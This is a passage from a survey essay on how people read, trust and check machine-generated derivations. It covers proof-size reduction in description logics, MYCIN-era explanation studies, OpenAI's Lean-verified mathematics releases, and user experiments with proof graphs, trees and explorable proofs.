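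The detailed proofs were nearly twice as long as the forgetting proofs, and their steps were about 10% simpler. But the hardest step in a detailed proof was on average 29% harder than the hardest step in the corresponding forgetting proof. Alrabbaa and colleagues conclude that forgetting proofs can hide complex inferences. The formula scores a step by its premises and conclusion, so it can miss difficult reasoning that a large step skips. The 10% may therefore understate how much the detailed proofs help.

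Ten people who often work with description logics tried several of these proofs. All of them found ELK's proofs easier once the program had minimised their size, but they disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with intricate steps. Some who preferred short proofs said that such proofs give a better overview. Choosing a smaller proof made of the same kinds of step therefore seems safer than making the steps larger, although this evidence comes from opinions and not from tests of understanding.

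### Boxes, lemmas and familiar terms

A display can also keep the whole proof and show only part of it. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) describes a viewer that lets the user hide everything beneath a statement, then bring back one step or the entire branch. In another layout, the proof starts as a single node between the premises and the conclusion, and the user pulls steps out of it from either end. FRANK's explanation blankets have a similar purpose.

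Collapsing a branch deletes nothing, but the user has to know which branches to open. Revealing the tree of 1,111 sub-goals one step at a time would take 111 clicks. A collapsed branch with a typing error at the bottom also looks the same as one without an error.

Hierarchical proofs, or *hiproofs*, name the hidden parts by grouping steps into labelled boxes, which can contain further boxes. A reader might see a box labelled "forecast from past figures" with the answer 14 million, and open it only if they want to check the regression. The label is more useful than a blank node, but it describes the method without showing how well it suits the case. A regression on two figures could have the same label as a regression on nine. The word "Obvious" in Xu and colleagues' Isabelle proofs is an extreme example of such a label.

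A lemma is a result that is proved once and then cited wherever it is needed. The calculation for the bacteria takes 21 lines when written as a numbered list in which each line cites the one before. Whether a lemma saves space depends on how often the proof uses it. For example, a lemma about the visitor's city pass lengthens the proof from three statements to four if she visits only the museum, but shortens it if she also visits the gallery.

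Lemmas also make a proof less direct. The visitor's question doesn't mention a pass, so someone reading up from the facts learns that she paid for one before seeing why it matters. In a long proof, the reader may have to remember a lemma for many pages or keep turning back to it.

Evonne can also leave out what the user probably knows already. The user supplies a list of familiar terms, and the program shows any statement that contains only those terms but omits its proof. Alrabbaa and colleagues tested this on SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, with four ready-made vocabularies, including one for general practitioners. They used 2,000 conclusions whose proofs involved at least five terms from the vocabulary, because they expected no improvement for the others.

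The proof got smaller in 770 cases. In 91 of these, it shrank to a single statement because the conclusion contained only familiar terms. In the other 679, it fell on average to between 68% and 93% of its original size, depending on the vocabulary. The remaining 1,230 proofs stayed the same size, although the selection favoured the method.

A physician can know two terms without knowing how the ontology connects them. In the 91 cases with one statement left, a user who asked why the conclusion was true would get only the conclusion again. A physician might be the ideal person to notice any false statement about familiar diseases in SNOMED CT, but the viewer could have hidden it in a branch the physician was presumed not to need.

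Searching for smaller proofs takes computing time. For the 327 conclusions beyond ELK's logic, a quick heuristic produced 325 proofs within a limit of five minutes each. A search that optimised size produced 279, and its proofs were only 5% smaller on average.

### Choosing steps for a particular reader

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a prototype that Wallis and Shortliffe built long before Evonne, which selected what to show according to the user's expertise. MYCIN's users could already get several rules in one explanation by adding a number to the WHY command, but they seldom did. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted the program to choose how much to show.

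Each concept has a score for complexity and another for importance. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between this rating and a limit two points above it, which leaves out those that are too simple or too hard. If the user asks for more detail, the limit rises by two points. The program always mentions the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise.

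Their main example explains how overactive parathyroid glands, which help to control calcium, can cause kidney stones. The ticks show what the program mentions:

| Link in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | | | |
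| More active bone-dissolving cells | 8 | 1 | | | ✓ |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The novice learns that the glands cause high blood calcium, which causes stones. The more expert user gets a longer explanation, in which high blood calcium stays only because it is important.

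Rules also have complexity scores, because two simple concepts can have a complicated connection. If a rule is too complex for the user, the program adds a short prewritten justification. At first, the program only summarizes a branched chain. In another dialogue, its summary attributes a patient's high blood calcium to immobility and cancer. The user has to ask for more detail to learn that both act by breaking down bone.

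All the explanations of the kidney stones also leave out how certain the rules are. The rule from bone breakdown to high blood calcium has a certainty of 0.6, and the rule from high calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones has a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN's model multiplies certainties along a chain, and the product for all seven rules is about 0.22. The novice reads two statements that one thing "is caused by" another, and could easily mistake a weak connection for a strong one.

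The method depends on scores that the system's builders enter by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge that fixed scores are a limitation and suggest computing them from the network of concepts instead. A single rating of expertise is also crude, since a kidney specialist may know little about bone.

### Proofs that only a machine reads through

A proof's length matters much less if nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, checks every step of a formal proof, however many there are. A person who trusts Lean can skip the proof, but still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement to make sure that the formal version means what it should, and check that the proof has no gaps, which Lean marks with the word "sorry".

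In August 2026, OpenAI released proofs by an early version of its Astra model for ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the release included a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs with no "sorry". Willison (2026) describes another document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. The Lean files can establish that the theorems hold, and the manuscript can explain the mathematics, but outsiders have no record of the run to compare the reconstruction with.

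On 6 October, OpenAI released far more: 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically review a major result for months or years before they accept it. A mathematician who spent one month on each family would need 31 years to read the release.

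Some mathematicians were amazed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote of a result related to the Riemann hypothesis that a human who proved it would win "an instant Fields Medal". Others objected to how OpenAI published the work. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes a statement, shared by Terence Tao, from a group that campaigns for human mathematics. The statement describes the release of over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and calls for a science centred on human understanding.

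Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. They came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). One would expect errors to survive there, but three cases are too few to estimate how common they are.

Formal checking doesn't make a manuscript readable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior academic tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one reader's opinion of one paper, and he was complaining about the writing, not the length. A Lean proof of the same result could settle whether it was true, but it wouldn't help him understand why.

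Better writing could help, as could the lemmas and named boxes that make smaller proofs easier to follow. But someone has to understand a proof well enough to decide which parts a reader needs. OpenAI also published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

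## Whether users want derivations and are persuaded by them

Shortening a proof is useful only if someone wants to read it. MYCIN's developers expected physicians to want its explanations, and most builders of later expert systems made the same assumption. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) argues that researchers since MYCIN had taken the need for explanations for granted, without a theory of why users would use them.

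### A survey of 146 physicians

Edward Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN's first explanation command, later helped survey physicians about what they wanted. For *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), he and Teach sent a questionnaire to two groups. The first was physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, of whom 85, about 90%, replied. The second was a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, of whom 61 replied. Almost half of the 146 respondents had no experience with computers.

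One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of a consultation system. The answers ran from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). These are some of the averages:

| The system should... | Average |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable, so that physicians can use it anywhere at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
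| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation was the physicians' top demand, and their answers varied less on it than on any other. The attendees who filled in the questionnaire again after the course made stronger demands overall, but the order of the demands was much the same.

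The table doesn't show that physicians care more about explanations than about accuracy, because the two demands about errors are for perfection. A physician who doesn't insist that a system *never* be wrong might still choose one that is right 95% of the time and explains nothing over one that is right 85% of the time and explains everything. The questionnaire didn't include such a choice, so physicians could demand things without giving anything up. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless call it clear that physicians will reject a system that gives its advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. They may be right, but the survey didn't give physicians any advice to accept or reject.

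Physicians may also have understood the word "explain" differently, with some wanting the chain of rules and others the medical reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive" and adapted to what the user knows, which requires much more than printing the rules.

They say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, because almost all the participants were academics or had academic affiliations. But in their recommendations they claim there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. The footnote's caution seems safer, especially as most of the second group never replied.

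### Twenty auditors

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson measured whether explanations change what people believe. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a large review of research on explanation, all of them had more than six years of experience, and the case was a hypothetical company that made medical products.

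The researchers wrote the system's conclusions and explanations themselves. They based the three kinds of explanation on work by Clancey and Swartout. In an invented example, the system concludes that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid bills. A *trace* gives the steps: overdue bills have risen from 10% to 18% of what customers owe, the reserve hasn't changed, and a rule says that such a reserve is too low. A *justification* explains that the rule exists because customers who pay late are more likely not to pay at all. A *strategy* explanation gives the overall plan, for example that the system examines customers' debts before warehouse stock.

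After a practice case with all three kinds of explanation, the auditors worked through the system's six conclusions. For each one, they could choose which kind of explanation to read. They rated their belief in the conclusion before and after reading the explanation, and the difference between the ratings measured its effect.

The explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs most. The auditors preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time on them.

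The study had only twenty participants, and its results could be interpreted in other ways. If the auditors chose which explanations to read, those who suspected a mistake might have asked for the trace, while those who were already half convinced asked for the justification. The justification would then look more persuasive than it was. The study also had no control group that rated each conclusion twice without an explanation, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the case for longer.

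The "traces" did not record any reasoning either, because no program had derived the conclusions. They were written in the style of a trace, so the experiment measured how that style affected belief. An unfaithful trace with the same wording would have had the same effect.

### Why a list of steps may not persuade

Ye and Johnson based their experiment on a theory of argument. Gregor and Benbasat make a similar prediction in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model. In that model, an argument moves from data to a claim through a warrant, a general principle that justifies the step, and the warrant may need backing of its own. In MYCIN's tetracycline example, the patient's age is the data, the advice against the drug is the claim, the rule itself is the warrant, and the damage to children's teeth is the backing.

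A trace gives the data and the warrant but not the backing. Clancey found this gap when he tried to teach from MYCIN's rules, and FRANK's explanation blankets and the proof trees of Datalog engines have it too. If Ye and Johnson's result holds generally, a display that shows only the steps leaves out the backing, which is the part most likely to change a user's mind.

The trace is still needed. In the forecast for country A, a typing error in the database turned 11 million people into 12 million and reversed the answer. A justification for fitting a straight line might be that populations seldom change course within ten years. That would be equally convincing with either figure, because it supports the method in general rather than this particular use of it. The 12 million figure appears only in the steps of the trace, so a designer who replaced them with the justification would probably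 make the display more persuasive but would certainly make the error harder to find.

### Did later studies agree?

Reviews of the field mostly report that users wanted derivations and were persuaded by them, though some of this agreement comes from citing the same experiment. Darlington writes in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* that research has "consistently" shown that justifications make non-experts more willing to accept a system, and that justification is the most effective kind of explanation. But the only study he cites for this is Ye and Johnson's, whose participants were experienced professionals.

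*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* provides some separate support. It found that most of users' opinions of a system depended strongly on whether it gave justifications, including how easy they found it to use. A justification shouldn't make a program much easier to operate, so users may have formed a generally favourable impression that influenced all their ratings.

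*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes a study of forecasting software in which Lawrence and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. The technical explanation, which resembles a trace, covered the forecasting method and the reasons for using it. The managerial explanation, which resembles a justification, covered what the forecast meant in light of the past figures. Both made people more willing to accept the forecasts and more confident in their decisions.

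The kind of explanation users want also depends on their expertise. Darlington draws on two other studies to argue that experts tend to prefer rule traces after the system has reached its conclusion, and use them to settle disagreements with the system, verify its advice and explore alternative diagnoses. Non-experts use justifications and definitions of terms more because they want to learn, much like the students who used GUIDON. These findings are compatible with Ye and Johnson's, since an experienced auditor might read a trace to check a conclusion and still find the justification more convincing.

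### When people open an explanation

Most expert systems gave explanations only on request, so an explanation had no effect unless the user asked for it. Gregor and Benbasat identify three occasions when users want one: when the output looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they need particular knowledge to help solve the problem. They add that people don't seem to use explanations that take too much effort to reach. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* compared explanations that appeared automatically with optional ones, and the results indicated that having to press even a single key may affect whether a user looks at an explanation.

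Darlington cites research in which users who did look at explanations were often disappointed, because the explanations were hard to understand and ignored differences between users. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Diez (2004) found that real applications seldom used the explanation methods researchers had developed, and that most expert systems of the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had three decades earlier.

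If people mainly ask for explanations of answers that surprise them, they will miss some of the errors that an explanation could reveal. Someone who expects country A to overtake country B will see nothing odd in the "yes" and have no reason to look for the typing error behind it. A user who expects the opposite will open the proof whether or not the answer is correct. Surprise helps users find errors when they know the subject well, but it is least useful to the people who most need the system.

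Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically if they don't get in the way, and otherwise linking to them. Automatic display would show everyone the figure of 12 million, but it would also show an argument for the answer to people who don't intend to check it.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

Lacave and Diez give two reasons for explaining a system's advice. Without an explanation, users can't reject the advice when it is wrong and are reluctant to accept it when it is right. A study that measures only acceptance tests the second reason, and it can count users' acceptance of wrong advice as a success.

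Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, users accept 60% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. One kind of explanation persuades them to accept 90% of both. Another helps them to tell the two apart, so they accept 90% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong. The last column adds the right advice they accept to the wrong advice they reject:

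| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 | 56 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps users judge | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation has a 12-point higher acceptance rate but produces 12 fewer correct judgements. It still produces more correct judgements than no explanation, because most of this system's advice is right. If only 20 of the 100 pieces of advice were right, the same rise in acceptance from 60% to 90% would reduce correct judgements from 44 to 26.

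People sometimes trust good advice too little. Gönül and colleagues cite experiments in which students kept ignoring a program's good advice even when they could see that it outperformed them and they were paid for their results. Users of commercial forecasting software also often adjust its forecasts and make them worse. In such cases, explanations might help even if they persuade people of good and bad advice alike.

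Gönül and colleagues' experiment shows that persuasion may have little to do with the quality of the advice. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a program's forecast for the next period, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and a justification. The students then made their own forecasts, and the researchers measured acceptance of the advice by how little the students changed the program's figures. Every student received the same graphs and forecasts, but the justifications were short or long, and confident or hesitant.

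Students accepted the ranges more readily when the justifications were long or sounded confident, though the forecasts were no better in those cases. Some of the effect of length may be reasonable, since explanations with more information were also more persuasive. A confident tone is harder to defend as a reason to accept a forecast, unless the program uses it only when its forecasts are more reliable. The tone of FRANK's templates doesn't vary with reliability, so they would describe the forecast for Ghana, with its error bar of 32 million people, in the same tone as a much more precise one.

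Even an explanation of a system's weaknesses can increase reliance on it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of a simulated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. They relied on it more if they had read why it might err, for instance because the shading from a tree can look like a person. In one experiment, the detector made either half or twice as many errors as people had made in an earlier test. The explanation about trees is equally true of both detectors, so it doesn't help a reader decide which one to trust.

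All these experiments used expert systems, forecasting programs or simulations of them, so they don't establish how much a language model's written reasoning raises trust in its wrong answers. Gönül and colleagues' result is a reason to test this, because a language model can produce a long and confident justification for almost any answer.

A better test gives people a problem with a known solution. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* also describes an experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which students had to find out which of several factories was polluting a river, and a computer suggested which pollutants to test for. Students who could ask the computer "why" did better. Because one factory was responsible, the researchers could measure how well the students solved the problem, not just how often they took the computer's advice.

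## Experiments on whether people can follow and check a derivation

Researchers have tested how well people follow and check derivations in school mathematics, description logic, Datalog and university-level proofs. Several of the experiments compared a graph or tree with ordinary text.

### Planted errors in school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how well people can find an error in a worked solution to a problem from GSM8K, a large collection of school mathematics questions. In one problem, a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The floor is 60 inches (5 feet) by 120 inches (10 feet), so its area is 50 square feet. A faulty solution might divide the 60 inches by 10 instead of 12, get a width of 6 feet and give an area of 60 square feet.

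The researchers used an existing dataset with nine types of planted error, including wrong unit conversions, wrong calculations and missing steps. Each solution had four to seven steps. They randomly assigned 129 undergraduates to one of four displays, and later dropped four people whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds.

The plain-text display gave the whole solution in paragraphs. The interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back. In the code display, each step was a line of pseudo-code that the user could run through. The graph had nodes for the numbers in the question, the intermediate values and the answer, linked by the operations between them. Each person judged ten solutions and named the faulty step if they thought there was one.

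| | Plain text | Interactive text | Code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Participants did significantly better with all three interactive displays than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at identifying the faulty step. For judging solutions, the three interactive displays did not differ significantly from each other, and no two displays differed significantly in time. The study is therefore evidence for interactive displays in general, but it doesn't establish that a graph is better than the other two.

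Unlike plain text, the interactive displays also put the problem next to the solution, summarised its numbers, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. Interactive text, which has these features but no graph, beat plain text by 7.1 points in judging solutions and 13.2 points in identifying the step, compared with 12.1 and 19.1 points for the graph. The remaining five or six points could be due to the graph or to chance. No group had a graph without colours and buttons, or colours without buttons, so the results don't show how much each feature contributed. Participants' ratings don't settle this either, because they varied with the display. For example, 97% of people with the graph gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, but only 57% of those with the code did.

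A bigger problem is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average for any display. A display could therefore improve people's scores just by making them more suspicious. Suppose one display leads people to reject 75% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones, while another leads them to reject 85% of wrong solutions and 30% of right ones. In this experiment, people using the first would score 76.5% and people using the second 83.5%. If nine in ten solutions were right, the scores would be 88.5% and 71.5%.

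The results for identifying the faulty step are harder to explain by general suspicion, because a person who was suspicious for no reason would seldom pick the right step out of four to seven. These results are the best evidence in the study, but they don't show how often people rejected correct solutions. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 judgements of correct solutions per display.

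Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per person, which would have been too tiring. It would have needed that many only if everyone had to see all nine types of error. Each person could have judged five correct and five faulty solutions, with the types of error divided among the participants.

The paper also gives the same value, H = 13.12, for the overall tests of three different sets of data (judging, identifying the step, and time), which is probably a copying mistake. This matters little for the graph, because the separate comparisons show a clear advantage over plain text. The results for interactive text are less certain, because their p-values of 0.047 and 0.045 are only just below the threshold of 0.05.

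A graph may expose some kinds of error better than others. A missing step, for instance, has no node to look at, just as Saint Helena had none in FRANK's graph. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between displays for any of the nine error types, and they take this as a sign that the benefits are general. But each participant saw each type only once, so the study was too small to detect most such differences.

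The participants could also have solved these problems themselves. An undergraduate who works out that the bathroom has an area of 50 square feet knows that an answer of 60 is wrong before reading the steps. Zhou and colleagues chose such people to study checking rather than problem-solving. The results may not apply to a user of FRANK, who has no independent way to work out the population of France in 2026.

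### Trees and text for logical proofs

Researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken compared displays of description-logic proofs, which are much harder for most people. In the first study, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, showed 16 students proofs of surprising conclusions from faulty medical ontologies. One ontology implies that there are no cell cultures:

```
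There are no cell cultures.
  STEP
    Every cell culture contains something that is
    both an atom and a cell.
      STEP
        Every cell culture contains a cell, and only cells.
        Every cell culture contains an atom.
          STEP
            Every cell culture is a material object.
            Every material object contains an atom.
    Nothing is both an atom and a cell.
      STEP
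        Anything that is both an atom and a cell
        is both an atom and a compound.
          STEP
            Every cell is a compound.
        Nothing is both an atom and a compound.
```

This is the short version, with ten statements and five steps. The faulty premise is probably that a cell culture contains only cells, since those cells contain atoms. The longer version spells out some trivial steps that the short one omits or merges. The students saw the trees in logical notation, and the researchers also turned each version into text by applying a fixed phrase to every step.

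Every student worked through four proofs aloud, one in each combination of long or short and tree or text. They rated the short proofs as easier than the long ones, whether they were trees or text. In a final ranking of the four formats, the short tree had the best median rank, 1.5, and the long text had the worst, 3.5. The long text ranked significantly worse than both short formats, and no other differences were significant. Many participants found the long text, which used the same phrases for every step, repetitive. A person writing the same proof would have left out the repetitions, so this comparison is a poor test of text in general.

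Participants rated how difficult the proofs seemed, which can be quite different from how well they understood them. The researchers had to exclude one participant who rated the proofs as easy without having understood them.

A later paper, *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022), describes this study and three larger online ones that measured performance. Students had sometimes spotted a false medical statement without needing the proof, so the researchers replaced the medical terms with nonsense words. A typical statement is "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes."

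The second study tested whether general reasoning ability predicts how well people do with proofs. Its 101 participants took a standard test of 16 reasoning puzzles and completed two logic tasks. In one of the logic tasks, they decided which statements could fill a blank in a proof tree. Their puzzle scores explained 30% of the variation in their scores on the logic tasks.

The third study, which Alrabbaa, Borgwardt, Knieriemen and other colleagues had presented earlier in a workshop paper (2021), is the most informative. Each of the 173 participants saw four proofs, one each as an interactive tree, a static tree, interactive text and static text. The interactive tree started with only the conclusion, and users clicked to open the premises. The interactive text appeared one sentence at a time, and users could highlight the premises of any statement. After each proof, participants answered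 three multiple-choice questions, such as which parts of a summary of the proof were wrong.

Participants ranked both kinds of tree above static text, and the interactive tree above the interactive text. But the type of display made no significant difference to their answers, or to the difficulty ratings they gave right after each proof. Their ability on the puzzles mattered more. People in the upper half by ability averaged 2.87 correct answers out of 12, compared with 1.90 for the lower half.

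These scores averaged 2.36, which is so low that a real difference between displays could easily have gone unnoticed. Each question had six possible answers, not counting "none of these" and "I don't know". If exactly one was right, guessing among the six at random would give an average of 2. About 60% of the participants had never worked with propositional logic, which is simpler than description logic, and a tree can't help someone who doesn't understand what the statements mean. Everyone also received the same payment however long they took, and Alrabbaa and colleagues suspect that many people hurried.

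The fourth study used easier proofs, with letters instead of nonsense words, and showed each of 108 participants either trees or text. The average score was still only 2.30 out of 6. Scores on the reasoning puzzles no longer predicted performance, so the researchers did no further tests. In their discussion, they nevertheless cite this study as one of two in which no display had an advantage, although only the third study provides evidence for that.

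### How hard is a single step?

If a proof is hard to follow, it may have too many steps or the steps may be too difficult. The 2022 study in which ten specialists disagreed about the trade-off between short proofs and simple steps included five comparisons of particular proofs. The specialists used Evee, a set of add-ons for the ontology editor Protégé, which generates proofs by several methods and lets the user open them one step at a time. These are the numbers of participants who preferred each proof:

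| First proof | Second proof | Preferred first | Preferred second | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps from LETHE | Forgetting, with LETHE | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Forgetting, with LETHE | Forgetting, with another tool, FAME | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| ELK's own proof | Forgetting, with FAME, minimised | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| ELK's own proof | ELK's proof, minimised | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ELK's proof, minimised | Detailed steps from LETHE | 0 | 10 | 0 |

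In the third row, participants compared only the steps in proofs that spicy ice cream cannot exist. In the other rows, they compared how easy the proofs were to understand.

LETHE's detailed steps did badly in the first row, which is about a type of gland, but were the unanimous choice in the last, which is about whether analysing is a kind of condition. Participants said the detailed proof in the last row was shorter and had simpler statements and steps. They seem to have been judging the particular proofs, so the study can't show which method is better in general. Alrabbaa and colleagues conclude that the best method is often subjective and that users should be able to choose. The study collected only opinions and didn't test whether participants understood the proofs they preferred.

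Measuring how hard each kind of step is separately would be more useful, because a program could then estimate how hard any proof made of such steps is. Borgwardt and colleagues mention earlier attempts, including a search through about 500 ontologies for understandable rules and a probabilistic model of how easy it is to understand a proof that uses a few rules.

Extending this to long proofs would require strong assumptions. In the simplest model, a reader has the same chance of following every step, and success on one step doesn't affect the next. With a 95% chance per step, a reader would follow all five steps of the cell-culture proof 77% of the time, but all the steps of a 100-step proof less than 1% of the time. Real readers learn as they go, so the model underestimates how often they would follow repetitive graphs. Someone who understands one of FRANK's regressions will probably understand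 the other 53. The model may overestimate how often readers would follow proofs that require them to remember an early result for many steps.

### Nemo: searching for derivations by their shape

A user who can follow every step of one proof may still want to know what else the rules do. The rule engine Nemo has a visual tool for this, which Méndez, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming*.

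One example is a program that finds the cheapest routes on a map of 10 places and 17 one-way roads. The program treats a single road as a route under one rule, and under another it can extend a route from place 1 by one more road, adding that road's cost. If the user clicks on the fact that place 9 can be reached from place 1 at a cost of 10, the tool displays the proof tree for that fact, which includes a road from 1 to 2 that costs 7 and a road from 2 to 9 that costs 3.

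The tool can also begin with a tree that has no facts in it. Suppose the user wants all the routes from place 1 with exactly three roads. They build a tree with one use of the first rule and two uses of the second:

```
route of three roads                  ?
  STEP extend the route
    route of two roads                ?
      STEP extend the route
        route of one road             ?
          STEP start with one road
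            first road                ?
        second road                   ?
    third road                        ?
```

Nemo searches for every derivation that contains this shape and fills in the blanks. On this map, it should find ten routes. Two of them end at place 9: one goes through 4 and 6 and costs 6, and the other goes through 4 and 2 and costs 11. The proof tree for the route that costs 10 would not have shown the user the route that costs 6.

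These queries are mainly meant for debugging. A programmer can see how two rules work together without changing the program, and can see how long each rule took. But the user has to know which shape to look for, so mistakes that nobody suspects are still hard to find.

Méndez and colleagues tried the tool with 14 students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with Datalog. In sessions averaging 77 minutes, each student repaired a faulty version of the route program and then used it to answer questions. All the students completed all seven tasks, the last two of which were to find the cheapest routes on larger maps, one with 100 places and 444 roads and one with 500 places and 2,284 roads.

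After each task, the students rated from 1 to 7 how easy it had been with the tools and how easy they imagined it would have been without them. The average difference was at least 2.5 points for every task. For finding routes, it was 3.57 points on the small map, 3.14 on the map of 100 places and 3.07 on the map of 500.

Nobody did the tasks without the tools, so the study can't show how much the tools helped. People can easily misjudge how hard a task would have been without a tool, especially one they have just used and liked. The interviewers also gave hints about the language and its rules when students asked, and some students understood the program only after getting them. Méndez and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as subjective support.

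They also take the ratings as a good sign that the tool can handle larger problems, which is less convincing because the gap between real and imagined difficulty could stay the same while both increased sharply. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so they had had more practice by the time they reached the largest map. One student said, "It doesn't scale very well", but still thought the tool much better than using Nemo alone. Another suspected that it wasn't designed for reading such a long derivation, although it worked well even then.

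The numbers 10, 100 and 500 are the sizes of the maps, not of the proof trees. The proof for a route with ten roads needs about 20 facts (ten roads and ten routes of increasing length), however many other places are on the map. A larger map makes the right route harder to find, but doesn't necessarily make its proof much harder to read.

### Explorable proofs

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) compared their tool with a realistic alternative, a written proof plus a chatbot. Their tool lets a reader try out a proof on particular numbers. One of its theorems is that *x*² − 1 is not prime for any whole number *x* greater than 2. The reader can move a slider to 5 and see each step of the proof worked out for that value. If they move it to 2, which the theorem excludes, *x*² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the steps that fail. Clicking on a statement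 shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it.

A language model translates the written proof into Lean, following it as closely as possible, and another model links the two versions. The program then runs the Lean proof on the reader's number and puts the results into the text. It finds the dependencies by comparing the facts available in Lean before and after each step.

The Lean proof is therefore a reconstruction of the written proof, and it may take a different route. One test outside the user study used the theorem that *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd *n*. The written proof factored *n*² − 1 as (*n* + 1)(*n* − 1), while the Lean proof replaced *n* with 2*k* + 1. Links taken from that Lean proof would show the reader how the Lean steps depend on one another, not how the written steps do. Even for one of the proofs in the user study, the program recovered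 only 19 of 22 dependencies.

Sixteen computer science students took part in the study. Each had 15 minutes to study a pair of related theorems with the new tool, and 15 minutes to study a different pair with the written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. Half used the new tool first. Afterwards, without either tool, the students described the proofs in their own words and answered questions about them.

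An instructor who didn't know which tool the students had used compared 40 pairs of descriptions for each of the two theorems. The instructor preferred the description written after using the explorable proof in 77.5% of the pairs for the first theorem and 90% for the second. On the other questions, the average correctness score was 2.59 out of 3 with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot.

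These are large differences for such a small study, though the instructor may have preferred some answers for their style of writing. In the pair printed by Kambhamettu and colleagues, both students describe the right method for showing that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The instructor preferred the answer with explicit formulas because mathematics students have to learn to be precise. The graders who assessed descriptions more closely agreed well on how detailed they were, but less well on how much understanding they showed.

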